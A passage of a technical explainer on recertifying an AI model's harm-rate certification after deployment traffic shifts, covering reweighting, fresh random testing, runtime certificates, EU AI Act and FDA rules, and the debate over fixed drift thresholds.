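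Testing many clusters produces false findings unless each test uses a stricter error rate, such as 0.25% for 20 clusters. Dolin and colleagues describe the task as finding the group, above a minimum size, whose performance has fallen most, and call this an open problem. They also suggest labelling the cases on which the model is least certain. This can find failures sooner, but such cases are unrepresentative, so the developer needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall harm rate.

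### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor was faulty, and the corrected distance is within a valid radius | Keep the certification |
| Harm is concentrated in one kind of prompt that a filter can recognise | Narrow the scope |
| The same kinds of prompt arrive in new proportions | Reweight the old results |
| New kinds of prompt have appeared, or the assistant's behaviour has changed | Test again on recent prompts |
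| The harm rate is clearly above 1%, or the new harm is severe | Suspend use, at least for the affected prompts |

Narrowing the certification to exclude role-play can preserve part of it after the role-play surge. The evaluation found 3 harmful replies to the 2,700 other prompts, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.29% on the rate of harmful replies for an assistant that declines all role-play. But a filter will miss some role-play prompts. If it misses one in ten, role-play still makes up about 6% of the prompts that get an answer. Combining the bounds for role-play and other prompts then gives 0.65%. This assumes that the missed prompts are no more dangerous than role-play in general, and attackers will try to make that assumption false.

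The developer should define the possible scopes before seeing the grades. If it excludes whichever topics happened to produce harmful replies, the bound for the remaining topics will be too low.

Whether to suspend use while graders work depends on how much harm the model could do in the meantime. At 10,000 prompts a day, a harm rate of 1.27% instead of 0.4% means about 260 extra harmful replies in three days. That may be tolerable if the replies are rude, but not if they help somebody build a weapon.

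### Reweighting old results

Importance weighting estimates the new harm rate from the old grades. Each evaluation prompt x gets a weight equal to the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in evaluation:

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

estimated rate = Σ w_i · h_i / Σ w_i

Here h_i is 1 if the reply to prompt i was harmful and 0 otherwise. The method requires covariate shift because it reuses old replies as evidence of how the assistant behaves now. Dolin and colleagues trace the method to early theoretical work on covariate shift, including a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

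In the role-play example, a role-play prompt has weight 0.4/0.1 = 4, and any other prompt has weight 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The estimated rate is (4 × 9 + 0.67 × 3)/3,000 = 1.27%, as expected.

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because a few prompts count for a lot. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size for these weights is 3,000²/6,000 = 1,500, half the original sample. This overstates the precision of the estimated harm rate, because most of the harmful replies are among the heavily weighted prompts. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which a fresh random sample of about 800 prompts would match.

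Reweighting is most useful for small shifts. If role-play rises only to 12%, the effective sample size is still almost 3,000, and the component bounds calculated earlier guarantee that the 1% limit is met. If it rises to 40%, those bounds combine to 2.4%, which exceeds the limit.

Reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, and the effective sample size does not reveal the gap. For example, the odd string that goes from 1 in 100,000 prompts to 2% should get a weight of 2,000, and the effective sample size calculated from the true distributions is about 73. But the 3,000 evaluation prompts probably don't include the string. If they don't, they all get the same weight of 0.98, and the formula gives 3,000 instead of 73.

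Weights estimated from embeddings can also collapse, as they did in Leong's experiments. Proportions of a few well-defined components are much safer to estimate.

### Testing again on recent prompts

A new test avoids weights. The developer draws prompts at random from recent traffic, grades the replies users received, and computes a new Clopper–Pearson bound. Using real replies avoids the errors Williams and colleagues found in simulated deployment.

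The smallest possible sample contains no harmful replies. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in n prompts would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. But an assistant with a harm rate of 0.4% has only a 30% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful reply. The developer should choose a sample large enough that a safe assistant will probably pass:

| True harm rate on recent prompts | Prompts to grade for a chance of at least about 80% | Most harmful replies allowed |
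|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 628 | 2 |
| 0.4% | 1,182 | 6 |
| 0.65% | about 4,300 | 32 |
| 0.8% | about 14,000 | about 120 |

If the assistant is as safe on recent prompts as it was in evaluation, about 1,200 fresh grades will probably re-establish the 1% limit. A team that grades 500 replies a day can finish in less than three days. If the test instead grades 1,568 replies and allows at most 9 harmful ones, the assistant has about a 90% chance of passing. But after the surge to 40% role-play, it would rightly fail the 1,182-prompt test more than 99% of the time.

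The developer has to fix the sample size in advance. Each test wrongly certifies an assistant at the limit up to 5% of the time, so two independent attempts can raise the chance of wrongly certifying it to almost 10%.

One of the tests that Dolin and colleagues propose also compares current performance with a fixed requirement, but its default assumption is that the model still meets the requirement. That is reasonable for raising an alarm. Recertification should start from the assumption that the model does not meet the requirement, as the suitability filter and the Clopper–Pearson calculation do.

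### Certificates with runtime conditions

A certificate can specify in advance how to respond to an alarm. In *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, Levy and Perl propose two stages. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability δ and a domain ε, which defines how far an input may vary through noise, formatting or phrasing. A statistical test then bounds the failure rate within that domain. During operation, a monitor checks whether conditions remain within ε. If an automatic braking system meets weather that the certificate doesn't cover, the monitor can trigger a "Minimum Risk Maneuver", a fallback that puts the vehicle in the safest available state.

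The measure of change here is whether current conditions lie inside ε, so the monitor could miss a change in how often permitted conditions occur. Levy and Perl's own risk budget shows why this matters:

total risk ≈ Σ ω_i · P(failure | ε_i) ≤ δ

The weight ω_i is the expected frequency of condition i. In the role-play surge, the evaluation covered every kind of prompt that appears, but the change in their frequencies alone pushes the total above the limit. A monitor of this kind therefore also needs to track the frequencies.

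The proposed numbers are also impractical. Levy and Perl suggest δ = 10⁻⁹ for the braking system and calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. This requires at least 2 × 10^18 images at 99% confidence, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. For the assistant, with an observed rate of 0.4% and a limit of 1%, the same inequality requires about 41,600 prompts at 95% confidence, while the Clopper–Pearson bound requires fewer than 800. The underlying method also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is often untrue for text with typing errors.

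*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, October 2026) describes a design that checks at every step whether an old certificate is still usable. It is for robots whose controllers keep a safety margin to allow for errors in their model of the world. A large margin makes the robot slow and a small one may be unsafe, so the controller starts with a large margin known to be safe and tests whether a smaller one is enough.

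1. For each candidate margin, a betting test records whether the error exceeded it. In one example, the evidence grows by 5% after each step without an excess and falls by 45% after each step with one. The controller issues a certificate when the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 steps in a row without an excess.
2. The certificate shows that the risk of an excess was below a level α at some time during the test. The controller keeps it permanently.
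3. At each later step t, the controller computes how much the risk may have risen since the test:

   d_t = max over test steps s of [L_x · ‖x_t − x_s‖ + L_u · ‖u_t − u_s‖ + Δ_t]

Here x is the robot's state, u is the control input, L_x and L_u are Lipschitz constants, and Δ_t bounds the effect of changes in outside disturbances. The controller may use the certificate only if d_t is at most α₀ − α, where α₀ is the highest permitted risk. Otherwise it uses another certificate or returns to the large margin.

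This is the same reasoning as the certified radius, but the distances are between single states and inputs, and the bound on disturbances has to be known or estimated separately.

In a simulated maze with α₀ = 0.30 and α = 0.25, crude bounds on the increase in risk made the certificates nearly useless, and the average margin stayed at 97% of the fallback. With bounds adapted to the shape of nearby obstacles, the average margin fell to 52%, and the average mission took 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. Both versions stayed within the risk limit in every run. A common alternative that controls only the long-run average risk exceeded the limit at some step in 99.5% of runs. Usable constants for the bounds can be derived from a robot's geometry, but nobody has them for a language model.

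The assistant's developer can still borrow two ideas. The first is to keep several certificates, for example for term time and school holidays, and reuse an old one when matching traffic returns and the assistant hasn't changed. The second is to divide the permitted error over repeated tests. Trakas and colleagues give about half of it to the first test and about 13% to the second. If the total is 5%, a second test with no harmful replies would need about 500 prompts, instead of the 299 needed when one test uses the full 5%.

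Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to whole systems in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Each component has a written contract that can include assumptions about distribution shift. When an assumption fails, the component reports that its output is unreliable, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler, verified controller. In their agenda, whoever writes the contract chooses how to measure the shift.

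### What the rules require

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The article does not specify a distance measure or a threshold. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

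The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, its procedure for showing compliance, after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, explains that this means a change to the system that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. *Article 43*, in the Commission's text from before the July 2026 amendments, makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider specified the changes in the first assessment. The article contains no numerical test.

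On a plain reading, a change in users' prompts is not a substantial modification, because the system itself is the same. The change still matters under Article 72 if it affects compliance. CERRE gives an example of an intermediate case. A hospital's risk-scoring system gets a planned update, and two other systems that use its scores may now receive inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them. Nobody has modified those two systems, but a monitor on their inputs could detect the shift.

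*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed some of its application dates, partly because technical standards were late. High-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amended Article 113, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections and fall under the general date of 2 August 2026, but they can have little practical effect until the requirements they refer to apply.

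A general-purpose assistant usually falls under other provisions. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories with the most capable models should update their safety reports when the case for a model's safety has materially weakened. Whether it has is a matter of judgement, and the code does not specify a distance between input distributions that would trigger an update.

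In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on plans for future changes to AI-enabled devices. A manufacturer can get specified changes authorised in advance, along with the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them. Draft guidance from January 2025 adds recommendations on monitoring performance after release. Neither document sets a general drift threshold. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools.

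Dunn and colleagues report that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML, the monitoring method for classifiers that can use a Wasserstein distance. They don't report that the specification requires any particular distance or threshold, and citing SafeML does not by itself create such a requirement.

### The dispute over a fixed trigger

Supporters of numerical rules want to remove discretion when a developer has most reason to misuse it, because a company that would lose revenue from a suspension can always find a harmless explanation for an alarm. Levy and Perl argue that a publicly fixed number makes a certificate falsifiable, because anybody can repeat the test against the same limit. However, their number is a failure rate, and their argument doesn't automatically apply to a distance. CERRE supports quantitative thresholds where feasible,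 to make the rules predictable, provided they don't favour particular technologies.

A legal limit on W1 would have trouble meeting that condition. The null distance on the same texts can be more than ten times as large with one encoder as with another, so a single limit could raise constant alarms with the first and perhaps none with the second. A regulator could require a specific encoder, but would then have to replace it as models and languages change, and each replacement would need new thresholds.

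Developers and attackers can also game a fixed limit. A developer can hide a one-day surge in a 30-day window or choose a very broad evaluation set. CERRE notes that providers can already choose strategically how broadly to define the first conformity assessment. Attackers who know the limit can keep their share of traffic below it.

The most serious objection is that the test can give false assurance, because any threshold high enough to avoid an alarm over the harmless influx of Portuguese speakers would also miss the dangerous new request from the previous section. There is little field evidence for choosing a better threshold, since Naveed and colleagues found that only 9 of 78 published monitoring approaches and tools had been evaluated in live production.

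These objections rule out a single legal threshold for all systems, and any rule under which a small distance keeps a certification valid. They are much weaker against a threshold that a developer sets for its own system before release, along with the encoder, reference sample, window and response. For the assistant, crossing the threshold could require the developer to grade 1,182 randomly chosen replies within three days, and the certification would stand if at most 6 were harmful. Grading a smaller random sample every month, whatever the distance, would give the developer some chance of catching harmful shifts that don't set off the alarm.
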